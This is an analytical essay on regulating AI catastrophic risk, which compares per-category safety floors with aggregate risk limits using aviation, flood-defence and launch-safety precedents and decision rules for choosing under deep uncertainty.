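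A maximum residual risk does not reveal the error. If the true risk from loss of control were 5, the system would still pass because the estimate is 0.1. To guard against neglect in the misjudged category itself, the regulator has to state the floor as required safeguards that apply whatever the estimate. This is a considerable advantage, because developers who set their spending by estimated risk will spend least where the estimate is lowest, and some of those estimates will be low only by mistake.

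Governments sometimes leave a risk out of their analyses. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that some climate models used by the US government left out extreme outcomes, and that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. A limit on total risk requires no safeguards for a category whose risk is counted as zero.

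But someone also has to estimate risks to decide which safeguards to require. Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some risks cannot be quantified, using the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people who must choose act as if they had assigned probabilities. On this view, a regulator who requires an expensive filter has implicitly judged that it is worth the money, and might as well include that judgment in the total.

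A floor can rest on a much rougher estimate than a limit on total risk. If a filter costs $10 million and might prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, it is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least one in 10,000. A regulator could be confident of that without knowing whether the true reduction was one in 5,000 or one in 50. A limit on total risk would need the more precise figure, because that figure determines how much extra risk the developer may take elsewhere. Phillips-Robins also doubts that numbers are enough when the probabilities are tiny and the losses enormous, and wants agencies to justify their policies in words as well.

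### Who bears the harm

Suppose a developer improves its protection against cyberattack and relaxes its protection against biological misuse, so that the total risk falls slightly. The companies whose networks are now safer benefit, but people with poor access to health care, who would suffer most in an epidemic, are worse off. They face more risk so that others can face less, probably without anyone having asked them.

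Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that morality requires everyone to have enough, but does not require everyone to have the same amount. This view is known as sufficientarianism. Applied to safety, it means that no group's protection should fall below an acceptable minimum, however much safer that would make others.

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims in this view. The positive thesis holds that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and the negative thesis holds that certain other principles, such as equality or priority for the worse off, do not apply above it. In a passage quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Casal objects that Frankfurt has not shown why the distribution above the threshold should not matter. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality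 and priority for the worse off but cannot replace them. Advocates of category floors need only the positive thesis, so they can also want the remaining risk to be low and fairly shared.

The greater difficulty is that limiting the risk in each harm category doesn't limit the total risk to any group of people. Suppose every category has a maximum of 1.5, and hospital patients face a risk of 1.4 from biological misuse and another 1.4 from attacks on hospital computers. Every floor is met, but the patients' combined risk is 2.8, while other people may face hardly any. A patient would presumably care about the total, not how a regulator had divided it. The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk to each person or group across categories.

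Such a limit would protect the patients better, but someone would have to predict who the victims would be. For a pathogen that nobody has made yet, that may be harder than estimating the number of deaths. Category floors are a rough substitute, and a fair one only where different categories mostly threaten different people. If a severe event in any category would harm everyone about equally, fairness gives no reason to prefer floors to a limit on the total.

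### Losses that cannot be repaid

People can recover from a power cut or a financial loss, but not from human extinction, and they might be unable to regain control from AI systems that had taken it. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that help identify systemic risks.

If a recoverable disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, people will have to rebuild once every thousand years on average. A permanent disaster with the same annual probability has about a 10% chance of ending everything at stake within a century, and a 63% chance within a thousand years. A rule that counts both equally as severe events would let a developer offset an increase in the risk of a permanent disaster with an equal reduction in the risk of a recoverable one.

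A regulator could prevent this without a floor by giving permanent losses more weight in the total. If one permanent disaster counted as 100 recoverable ones, a developer would have to prevent, on average, 100 recoverable disasters for each permanent one it added. Death is also irreversible, and people accept small risks of death for money or convenience every day, so irreversibility alone cannot rule out every trade.

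The weight in this solution is hard to choose. Phillips-Robins reports that some researchers consider extinction far worse than a disaster that killed most people but left recovery possible, because extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future. Someone who agrees might choose a weight of a million where someone else would choose 100, and we can't tell from past losses which of them is right. A regulator who chose badly could correct the rule after a recoverable disaster, but nobody could after a permanent one. That is a good reason to keep risks of permanent disaster out of the offsetting altogether.

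The floor would still have to allow some risk, since almost any advanced AI system might carry a tiny risk of permanent harm. It would prevent a developer from trading that risk off against other harms, but whoever set the floor would still be weighing the risk against the technology's benefits. Phillips-Robins also points out that policies against catastrophe generally reduce the risk of extinction too. Where the same safeguards reduce both risks, a separate floor for permanent harm may change little in practice.

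### Money spent on minor harms

After 2001, the US Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the federal money for preparing states against terrorism. Bier reports that this guarantee divided about 40% of the money equally among the states, whatever their size or risk, and that critics complained that Wyoming got more per person than New York. Some states then did the same for their counties. An official in a rural county in Washington state said the county was receiving equipment that it would not use and that could have gone to Seattle.

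Bier's model also shows that protecting a minor target can do harm even when the protection is free. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of success in a minor category, where success does 1 unit of damage, and a 20% chance in a serious one, where it does 10. Half the attackers want only publicity and value success in either category equally, so they choose the minor one because it is easier. The other half want to do damage, so they choose the serious one. The average damage per attack is 1.25. If a floor cuts the chance of success in the minor category to 10%, the publicity-seekers also move to the serious one, and the average damage rises to 2.

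The grant rule set a minimum for spending. A maximum for exposure would have cost nothing in places that were already safe enough, and it would cost nothing for the minor category in this example, whose exposure was only 0.5. A maximum residual risk wastes less money on minor harms than required safeguards do, but it depends on an accurate risk estimate, and required safeguards still protect people when the estimate is wrong.

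A regulator can reduce the waste by requiring safeguards only where a severe event is plausible, as capability thresholds are meant to do. It then has to resist demands to require them more widely. Bier describes how a federal programme intended for the largest and highest-risk cities grew from 7 cities to 80 within about a year.

Money spent on preventing one category of harm can't be spent on another, even if both are serious. In *Laws of Fear*, the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that precaution against every possible danger is incoherent, because guarding against one danger takes resources from guarding against others. In *Terrible Ifs*, a review of the book, Friedman applies the same reasoning to defence policy. This objection is strong against an open-ended list of floors but much weaker against a short list of very serious harms.

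### Treating the minimum as enough

A minimum gives no reason to exceed it, even when doing so would cost almost nothing, as the bank associations objected in their own case. Regulators may also start calling a system safe when it is just within every maximum, although those limits may reflect what developers could achieve when the rule was written.

A regulator may require nothing more once a floor is met, which is the practical version of Casal's objection to the negative thesis. The regulator can avoid this by making the floor a condition for release and separately requiring any further safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents. If a rule combines separate floors with an aggregate limit, the limit can also force some reduction beyond the floors.

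### When the floors cannot all be met

A regulator might give the floors absolute priority, so that no other spending could begin until every category had reached its minimum. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that if a society treated people's minimum needs this way, nobody could have more than the minimum. There will always be rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent, so society would have to spend all its discretionary money on ever harder cases.

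The philosopher Carl Knight (not the economist Frank Knight) makes a similar objection. In *Enough Is Too Much*, he sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever matters. Under absolute priority, raising one person from 99 to 100 takes precedence over any benefit, however large, to any number of people who already have 100. He suggests giving the minimum extra weight instead, so that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a small shortfall. This would be dangerous for safety floors, because a developer can always claim that the benefits of its product are large enough.

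Suppose the floors limit the remaining risk in each of three categories to 1. Without safeguards, the biological risk is 8, and each halving costs one unit of money. The cyber risk is 4, and each halving costs two units. The risk from loss of control is also 4, but each halving costs three units. Meeting all three floors costs 13 units, and only 7 are available.

| Response | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total | Floors met |
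|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every maximum to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Put loss of control last | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Put loss of control first, then biological misuse | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Withhold the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering all the floors of protection produces the same total as putting loss of control last, but with no risk above 2. If attackers can switch between categories, it is the better of the two. But it meets none of the original floors, so a regulator who only counted how many floors were met would prefer to leave loss of control at 4. Critics of Frankfurt raise the same problem about people, arguing that a policy that maximises the number who have enough will help those just below the threshold and neglect those far below it. Carl Knight reports that some sufficientarians respond by giving priority to whoever is furthest from having enough, which in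 this example also means lowering all the floors together.

Ranking the harms makes more sense when one of them is permanent. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be irreversible might accept a total of 9 to bring that risk down to 1. The developer and the regulator should agree on the ranking before they know which floor will be hardest to meet, because otherwise they will tend to rank the hardest category last.

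A government that cannot afford to protect all its cities has to lower its floors or rank them, because the cities are there either way. A developer that cannot meet every floor can usually withhold its system or release it to fewer people. Often the only obstacle is that the safeguards would make the product unprofitable or late, and the developer can meet the floors by spending more or waiting. Withholding therefore seems the right default for a new AI system, while lowering or ranking floors is better suited to dangers that exist whatever anyone decides.

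The zeros in the last row, however, make withholding the system look better than it is, because they count only the risk from this system. Withholding it also gives up its benefits, which might include better defences against cyberattack. If a competitor releases a similar system with weaker safeguards, the public may face more risk than before. A company acting alone cannot prevent this, but a regulator with authority over both companies can do so by applying the same floors to both.

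## How categories are drawn and a total is divided among them

The risk that a category floor permits depends on how the regulator sorts harms into categories. If all cyberattacks form one category with a maximum risk of 1, a developer may leave a cyberattack risk of 1. If the regulator splits that category into attacks on infrastructure and other cyberattacks, each with the same maximum of 1, the developer may leave a risk of 2 in total.

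### Splitting and merging

Merging two categories lets the developer offset one risk against the other. If each category had a maximum of 1 and the merged category has a maximum of 2, the permitted total stays the same, but either risk can now rise to 2 if the other falls to zero. If the merged category has a maximum of only 1, the rule is stricter than before, because the two risks together can no longer exceed 1.

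A hypothetical system has a risk of 1.3 from biological misuse, 0.2 from chemical misuse, 0.8 from attacks on infrastructure and 0.7 from other cyberattacks, in the same units as the earlier examples.

| Categories and their maxima | Largest total permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological 1, chemical 1, cyber 1 | 3 | Fails on biological (1.3) and cyber (1.5) |
| Biological 1, chemical 1, infrastructure 1, other cyber 1 | 4 | Fails on biological (1.3) |
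| Biological and chemical together 2, infrastructure 1, other cyber 1 | 4 | Passes |

The system goes from failing two categories to passing every category without any new safeguards. This re-sorting doesn't affect an aggregate limit, because the total is 3.0 however the regulator divides it. Adding an aggregate limit of 3 would cancel the extra risk that splitting permits. It would not cancel the effect of merging, since this system would meet the limit with a biological risk of 1.3.

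The doubling applies to risks that add up, such as accidents or attacks by different people. When a single attacker chooses the weakest route, the expected damage stays at 1 no matter how many routes have that maximum.

US regulators made a merger of this kind when they changed the launch rules to simplify licensing. The old rules set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, according to Koessler and colleagues, and the new rules set a combined limit of 100 in a million. The permitted total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million. But a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no risk from the other two hazards would have failed the old rules and would pass the new ones.

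Launch safety rules still include some separate limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists a risk limit of one in a million per launch for the most endangered member of the public, alongside the limit of one in 10,000 for the public as a whole. The individual limit stops an operator from concentrating the permitted risk on the people who live nearest the launch site.

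### Fitting the limit to its scope

Koessler and colleagues give a principle that prevents the doubling: all else equal, a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. When a regulator splits a category with a maximum of 1, the new maxima should add up to 1, though they need not be equal.

The meaning of a risk limit also depends on its unit of time. Aviation limits risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year, so the same number would mean very different things in the two industries. For AI, a 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within a year of an AI system's release could leave out much of the biological risk.

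A limit on each AI model's total risk lets the combined risk grow with the number of models. If the limit is 3, ten models may carry 30 between them, and a company could double its allowance by releasing two models instead of one. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattack, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes. They warn that if companies are allowed to take into account the risk from competitors' expected systems, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

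A regulator can sort harms by type, such as deaths, injuries and economic damage, and can then divide each type by route, for example by counting deaths caused by pathogens separately from those caused by cyberattacks. Sorting only by type avoids putting a monetary value on deaths, but it lets a developer offset more deaths from a pathogen with fewer from power cuts. Sorting by route as well prevents this. Koessler and colleagues also see practical advantages in sorting by route, because the evidence is better for some routes than for others, capability thresholds usually concern one domain, and different government departments may hold the relevant information.

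Researchers have not agreed on a list of AI risk categories. Chin finds the existing groupings of catastrophic AI risks fairly subjective. Some researchers sort risks by who would be accountable, others by whether the risk arises before or after deployment, and others by how advanced the AI is. Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, and whether several systems must interact to cause the harm.

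A regulator has to choose category boundaries for a purpose. When each category has its own floor, a boundary between two harms limits how far better protection against one can make up for weaker protection against the other. A boundary therefore belongs where that trade would be objectionable, for instance because the two harms fall on different people or only one of them is permanent. Where nobody would object, a boundary adds work for assessors and may raise costs without protecting anyone better.

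### Where one in a billion comes from

Aircraft regulators derived their limit for each catastrophic failure from a total. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the calculation to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that the systems of a new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

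Checking an aircraft against that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions" related to its systems and gave each an equal share. (A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all flight instruments, whatever faults cause it.) The calculation was

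(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The first two figures were rough estimates based on accidents, but the third was not. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European version of the guidance, describes the assumption of about 100 conditions as arbitrary. The assumption was needed because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has analysed all its systems together.

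If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, they would cause three catastrophes per 10 million hours, three times the target. If it had only 20, the same limit would keep the total to a fifth of the target, and the manufacturer would be paying for more reliability than the target requires. Even if the count of 100 is right, the total could reach three times the target, because the FAA may accept up to three in a billion for each condition as "on the order of" one in a billion.

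An aircraft with too many conditions may still meet the target if most of them are well below the limit. If 50 of the 300 were at the limit and the other 250 at a tenth of it, the total would be three-quarters of the target.

The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under this guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, and it does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate. A manufacturer that meets the figure can still fail the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. These requirements give some protection even when the assumed count is wrong, and regulators would probably see from accident records if the total were far too high. An AI regulator who copied the calculation would have no accident rate to start from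 and no comparable record for correcting mistakes.

### Preventing splitting and offsetting inside a category

Aviation rules also make it hard for a manufacturer to gain by splitting a failure condition into its separate causes. The manufacturer must add up the probabilities of every combination of faults that leads to the condition, then compare the sum with the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. In the FAA's worked example, the probabilities of seven such combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion for a flight of 2.5 hours, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, just under the limit. If each combination had its own limit of one in a billion, the condition could be seven times as likely as the current limit allows.

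An AI regulator could likewise define a category by its outcome, such as mass deaths from a pathogen, and add up the risk from every route to it. A developer could not then increase its allowance by listing more routes.

The design in the FAA's example still fails, because other rules restrict offsetting within the category. One combination pairs a hidden fault, which crews may not notice for many flights, with a second fault that triggers the catastrophe. The second fault is rare enough to make their joint probability acceptable. But the hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the limit for hidden faults in such pairs is 1 in 1,000, however rare the second fault is.

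In another combination, the hidden fault is rare but the second fault occurs about twice in 100,000 hours, which exceeds the maximum of once in 100,000 hours. That maximum limits the danger to an aircraft that already has the hidden fault. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule to stop a developer from justifying very weak monitoring by saying that its filters almost never fail.

### Dividing a flood limit into unequal shares

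Dutch flood engineers also divide a total, but into unequal shares. They start from a maximum probability of flooding for a line of defences and divide it among the ways the defences can fail. For example, water can flow over a dike, seep beneath it and wash out the soil, or make its inner slope slide. They also set aside a share for failures they do not assess individually.

Suppose the maximum allowed chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 a year, and an engineer assigns 30% of it to overflow, 30% to seepage, 10% to sliding and 30% to everything else. The limit for floods caused by seepage is then 3 in 10,000 a year. But seepage can break through in many places along a dike. If the dike has ten stretches that could fail independently, the limit for each is only about 3 in 100,000 a year.

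The number of stretches plays the same role as the 100 failure conditions in aviation. If there are really 20 independent stretches, the probability of a flood from seepage could be about twice its allotted share. A longer line of dike therefore needs a stricter limit for each stretch, even if the soil and water level are the same throughout.

Unequal shares let the engineer give more of the total to a mechanism that is expensive to control. This is a kind of offsetting, but it happens when the limits are set, before anyone knows how a particular design will perform. A regulator could divide an AI limit the same way, setting a higher maximum for cyberattack if that risk is expensive to reduce and a lower one for biological misuse. A developer could not then change the shares after seeing its own estimates.

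### How the list affects the estimates

The choice of categories also affects people's estimates of the risks. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, divided the same range of possibilities into different lists and asked people to judge the probability of each item. Whichever list people saw, their judgements tended towards equal probabilities for its items. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

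A simple formula illustrates how this could affect a safety rule. Suppose an assessor believes that 10% of the risk comes from biological misuse, 60% from cyberattack and 30% from loss of control, but the reported share of each item is

0.7 × the share the assessor believes + 0.3 ÷ the number of items on the list.

The 0.3 is a hypothetical strength for the drift.

| | Assessor's belief | Reported with three categories | Reported with cyberattack split into four |
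|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Cyberattack, all kinds | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| Loss of control | 30% | 31% | 26% |

Splitting the cyberattack category raises its reported share by ten percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. If a regulator divided a total limit of 3 in proportion to the reported shares, the maximum for cyberattack would rise from 1.56 to 1.86, and the other two maximums would fall.

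The drift is likely to matter most where assessors know least, which for AI probably means loss of control. A regulator can check for it by giving groups of assessors different lists of harms and adding up their answers into the same broad categories. If the results differ systematically between groups, the estimates depend partly on which list was used. The check is less useful where assessors have data on each harm to work from.

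### Harms that the list leaves out

Neither category floors nor an aggregate limit covers a harm that is missing from the list of categories. Developers usually assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control. Chin examines three other catastrophic risks: gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. An omission matters more when the list is short. If an aircraft assessment misses one of 100 equal failure conditions, the true total is about 1% higher than the estimate, but if an AI assessment misses one of four equal categories, it is a third higher.

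Aircraft designers can list an aircraft's functions and ask what happens when each one fails. A general-purpose AI model has no complete list of functions, because people keep finding new uses for it.

One response is to add a catch-all category for every other harm. This category could be a reserve, as in the flood example. With a total limit of 3, the regulator might hold back 0.6 and allow the listed categories to add up to 2.4. The reserve makes room for an omitted harm but does not limit it. If the omitted harm had a risk of 2, the true total could be 4.4. Requiring developers to show that the risk from all other harms is below 0.6 would not help much, since nobody can estimate the risk of a harm that nobody has described.

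Required safeguards can protect people from such harms without an estimate. Aviation regulators rely on them for emergency lighting and for escape slides, which are useful whatever caused the evacuation. The FAA considers the probability of failures in this equipment impossible to determine because so many different events can lead to an evacuation. It exempts the equipment from the numerical limits and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. Its European counterpart, EASA, does the same in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

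Some AI safeguards also work across categories. A developer that releases a model in stages, watches how people use it and can withdraw it quickly is partly protected against harms it did not foresee. Chin groups safeguards by the features of the risks they address. Checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and securing the model help against many kinds of intentional harm, while analysing the causes of past failures helps against accidents. None of these safeguards covers every harm, since identity checks do not prevent accidents and a developer cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it.

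The FAA's figure also leaves out a known danger, errors by crews or maintenance workers, because the agency does not consider it feasible to calculate their probability. Specialists instead check whether people will recognise a warning and have time to act on it. If they will not, the manufacturer may have to change the design. Aviation thus has a numerical limit for failures whose probability can be calculated and separate requirements for human error.

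Regulators can also look for harms missing from their list by examining a system in more than one way. Assessors go through an aircraft zone by zone to see what is installed close together, and they consider outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. They do this mainly to check that failures are independent, but the FAA notes that it may also reveal failures nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Someone assessing an AI model could similarly examine every tool and network the model can reach, instead of looking only for the listed harms.

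### When to add or drop a category

Adding a category for every new concern would lead to the spending on minor harms that Bier described. Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing which effects to include based on the type and amount of harm and whether someone could intervene effectively later. They think limits on AI developers are especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company later in the chain could be held accountable instead. These criteria suggest three tests for a proposed category.

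The first test, severity, is whether one event, or a series of events with a common cause, could do very serious damage. The assessor should judge this by the worst plausible case, because an average over many harmless uses would hide that case.

Plausibility requires a believable path from the model to the harm, but not a past example. Chin divides such a path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. If nobody can describe the steps, a regulator has little basis for a separate category and has to rely on safeguards that work across categories.

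A new category should also need different safeguards from the existing ones. If existing safeguards would handle a newly recognised harm just as well, the regulator can put it in an existing category and leave the maximum unchanged. Sudden and gradual loss of control probably belong in separate categories under this test. Operators may be able to shut down a system that suddenly acts against them, but a shutdown is much less useful if society has slowly come to depend on AI for important decisions.

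Effects on jobs are a harder case. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a rule might cover only harms that an AI system causes directly, which would leave out workers whose jobs it takes over. Chin observes that people often neglect such indirect effects, such as mass unemployment leading to political instability. That harm is plausible and could be severe, but no safeguard built into one model would prevent it. Governments therefore have good reason to address it by means other than a rule about releasing individual models.

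Before dropping a category, a regulator should assess what its risk would be without safeguards. The residual risk may be low only because the safeguards work, and dropping the category would remove the requirement to keep them. When a category is dropped, the total limit should usually fall too. If a limit of 3 covered three categories and one is dropped, leaving the limit at 3 would let the other two use the whole allowance.

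If a regulator adds a fourth category to three that each have a maximum of 1, it could keep the permitted total at 3 by reducing every maximum to 0.75, but some systems that used to pass would then fail. Developers of those systems would have a reason to argue against the new category, however serious the harm it covers.

### Serious harms short of catastrophe

A rule that counts only catastrophes can permit many smaller harms. Suppose a severe event is one that kills at least 1,000 people. A system expected to cause one event with 2,000 deaths every 10,000 years has a risk of 1. A system expected to cause 20 events with 900 deaths each over the same period has a risk of 0, although it would kill nine times as many people.

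Aviation avoids this by setting a limit for each level of severity. The FAA's limits for the three most serious classes are roughly as follows.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

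Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. A hazardous failure that killed 2 people and a catastrophic one that killed 200 would therefore have the same maximum for expected deaths, 2 per 10 million hours.

American and European regulators long disagreed about whether to separate hazardous failures from major ones. The Europeans did, while the FAA's 1982 guidance combined them. The FAA added the hazardous class to its rule in 2024. Without that class, a regulator using the limits in the table would have to treat a failure that could kill a few people either as major, which would make the limit 100 times looser, or as catastrophic, which would make it 100 times stricter.

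According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators set one limit on an individual's risk of death and another on the risk of accidents that kill several people at once. The individual limit is often one in a million a year, and it covers small accidents as well as large ones.

An AI regulator could likewise set a looser maximum for serious events below the catastrophic level. Such events are more frequent, so the regulator might be able to check estimates against actual incidents within a few years. Deaths and financial losses are easiest to count. Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting harms such as discrimination and disinformation just because they are harder to measure, though a regulator would need a way to measure them before setting a maximum.

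The case for a separate floor is weaker where courts or regulators can deal with a harm after it first happens. If an AI system gives bad medical advice in one hospital, the hospital can stop using it, patients can sue, and a medical regulator can require changes before the harm spreads. If criminals use a model to shut down hospital computers in one city after another, those remedies may come too late for many patients, even if no single attack is a catastrophe. Harms of that kind need their own floor because they are serious, they can recur quickly, and preventing them depends on safeguards only the developer can provide.

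## What theories of choice without reliable probabilities recommend

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities. These rules divide protection among categories of harm in quite different ways, and none of them leads to a minimum in every category unless the regulator adds a further premise. Such minimums may therefore seem natural for a different reason: if nobody can say how likely a biological attack or a cyberattack is, a regulator may feel unable to trade protection against one for protection against the other.

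### Ellsberg's urns

Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, all of them black or red, but nobody says how many there are of each. You choose an urn and a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A for either colour.

No single set of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B must think that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. By the same reasoning, they must also think that red has less than a 50% chance there. But every ball is black or red, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

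Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. He was challenging the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which a rational person acts as if they had given every event a probability and then picked the option with the best average result. Savage's own choices violated the theory when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg's explanation is that when information is poor, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

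The urns show that caution about unknown odds can be orderly, but not that a regulator ought to be cautious in this way, and later experiments give some reason to doubt it. *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) found that the preference for known odds seems to disappear when people judge a vague bet without a clearer one to compare it with. A preference that depends on how the options are presented is a weak basis for a safety rule. For example, a regulator who reviewed cyberattack and loss of control together might be warier of loss of control, where the evidence is thinner, than one who reviewed only loss of control.

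### Four rules

Let *H*(*a*, *s*) be the harm that remains if the regulator takes action *a* and the world is in state *s*. Let *M* be the set of probability distributions that the regulator cannot rule out, and let *E*(*a*, *P*) be the average remaining harm under action *a* if *P* is the right distribution.

*Worst-case expected utility* judges each action by the distribution that makes it look worst:

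choose the *a* with the lowest value of [max over *P* in *M* of *E*(*a*, *P*)].

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) states the rule in terms of benefits, so the decision-maker maximises the minimum expected benefit. The rule explains why many people prefer to bet on urn A in Ellsberg's example. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour could be worth as little as $40 on average, compared with $50 for urn A.

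Under one of their axioms, which concerns hedging, a person who is indifferent between two options must consider a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, half a bet on black and half a bet on red from urn B together pay $50 whatever the urn contains, which removes the uncertainty that made each bet unattractive.

*Unanimity* is more demanding, because it ranks one action above another only if every distribution agrees:

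*a* is better than *a*′ if and only if *E*(*a*, *P*) < *E*(*a*′, *P*) for every *P* in *M*.

When the distributions disagree, the rule does not rank the actions. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, adds an assumption he calls inertia, which is that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. He says that inertia is consistent with rationality but that rationality does not require it. Without inertia, the choice between actions that the rule cannot rank would be arbitrary.

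*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, does not use probabilities. The regret of an action is the difference between the harm it leaves and the least harm that any available action would have left in the same state:

choose the *a* with the lowest value of [max over *s* of (*H*(*a*, *s*) − min over *a*′ of *H*(*a*′, *s*))].

*Satisficing across many models* looks for an action that is good enough in as many cases as possible. The regulator sets a target *T* and runs each action through a large number of models:

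choose the *a* for which *H*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *T* in the largest share of models *s*.

This is a simple version of Lempert and colleagues' advice for deep uncertainty, which is to look for strategies that do well enough across a wide range of plausible futures instead of best in one. Counting models this way gives each equal weight, which is close to assuming that they are equally probable.

### One unit of protection for two harms

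Suppose a regulator has one unit of protection to divide between biological misuse and cyberattack. The fraction of the unit spent on each risk removes the same fraction of its harm. Without protection, the harm from biological misuse, *b*, could be anywhere from 1 to 9, and the harm from cyberattack, *c*, anywhere from 0.5 to 12. Nobody can say which values are more likely, and any combination is possible.

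If a share *x* of the unit goes to biological protection and the rest to cyber protection, the remaining harm is

(1 − *x*)*b* + *xc*.

The worst case for every division is *b* = 9 and *c* = 12, which leaves harm of 9 + 3*x*. This is smallest, at 9, when *x* is zero, so the worst-case rule gives everything to cyber protection.

The unanimity rule cannot rank any division of protection between biology and cyber above another, including all-biology and all-cyber. Moving protection from cyber to biology reduces harm if *b* is larger than *c* and increases it if *c* is larger. Both are possible, so for any two divisions, some distributions favour one and some favour the other.

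Minimax regret takes a little more work. With hindsight, the best choice would have been to spend the whole unit on the larger harm and leave only the smaller one. If biological misuse turns out to be larger, the regret is

(1 − *x*)*b* + *xc* − *c* = (1 − *x*)(*b* − *c*),

which is at most 8.5(1 − *x*), when *b* is 9 and *c* is 0.5. If cyberattack turns out to be larger, the regret is *x*(*c* − *b*), which is at most 11*x*, when *c* is 12 and *b* is 1. Increasing *x* reduces the possible regret about biology and increases the possible regret about cyberattack, so the maximum is lowest where the two are equal:

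8.5(1 − *x*) = 11*x*, so *x* = 8.5 ÷ 19.5 = 0.436.

The regulator gives about 44% of the unit to biological protection and 56% to cyber protection. Its maximum regret is then 4.8, compared with 8.5 if it gives everything to cyber protection and 11 if it gives everything to biological protection.

The satisficing answer depends on the target. Suppose the regulator counts every combination of *b* and *c* equally. With a target of 8, giving 20% to biology works best and meets the target in 91% of cases. With a target of 10, any share for biology from zero to a third succeeds in every case. With a stricter target of 4, the regulator does best by spending everything on cyber protection, which succeeds only when the biological harm is low, in 37.5% of cases.

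| Rule | Biological protection | Cyber protection |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | 0% | 100% |
| Unanimity | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Minimax regret | 44% | 56% |
| Satisficing, target of 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Satisficing, target of 8 | 20% | 80% |
| Satisficing, target of 10 | 0% to 33% | 67% to 100% |

### What a floor needs besides uncertainty

Being unable to compare two risks does not by itself justify a floor for each. Under unanimity, dividing the unit equally is neither better nor worse than leaving biological misuse with no protection, so the rule permits floors but does not require them.

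Unanimity does not forbid offsetting either. Suppose a new technique makes cyber protection cheap, and a developer wants to weaken its biological protection in return. Each percentage point of biological protection it gives up adds at most 0.09 to the harm, while each point of cyber protection it gains removes at least 0.005. The trade therefore reduces the harm under every distribution if the developer gains more than 18 points of cyber protection for each biological point it gives up. To weaken cyber protection instead, it would have to gain more than 12 biological points for each cyber point. Bewley describes a similar gap in betting, where two people will bet against each other only if one's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest.

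These exchange rates come from the ranges, so better evidence would lower them. A regulator who wants an absolute ban on offsetting needs a reason that would still hold if the evidence improved, such as that one of the harms is permanent.

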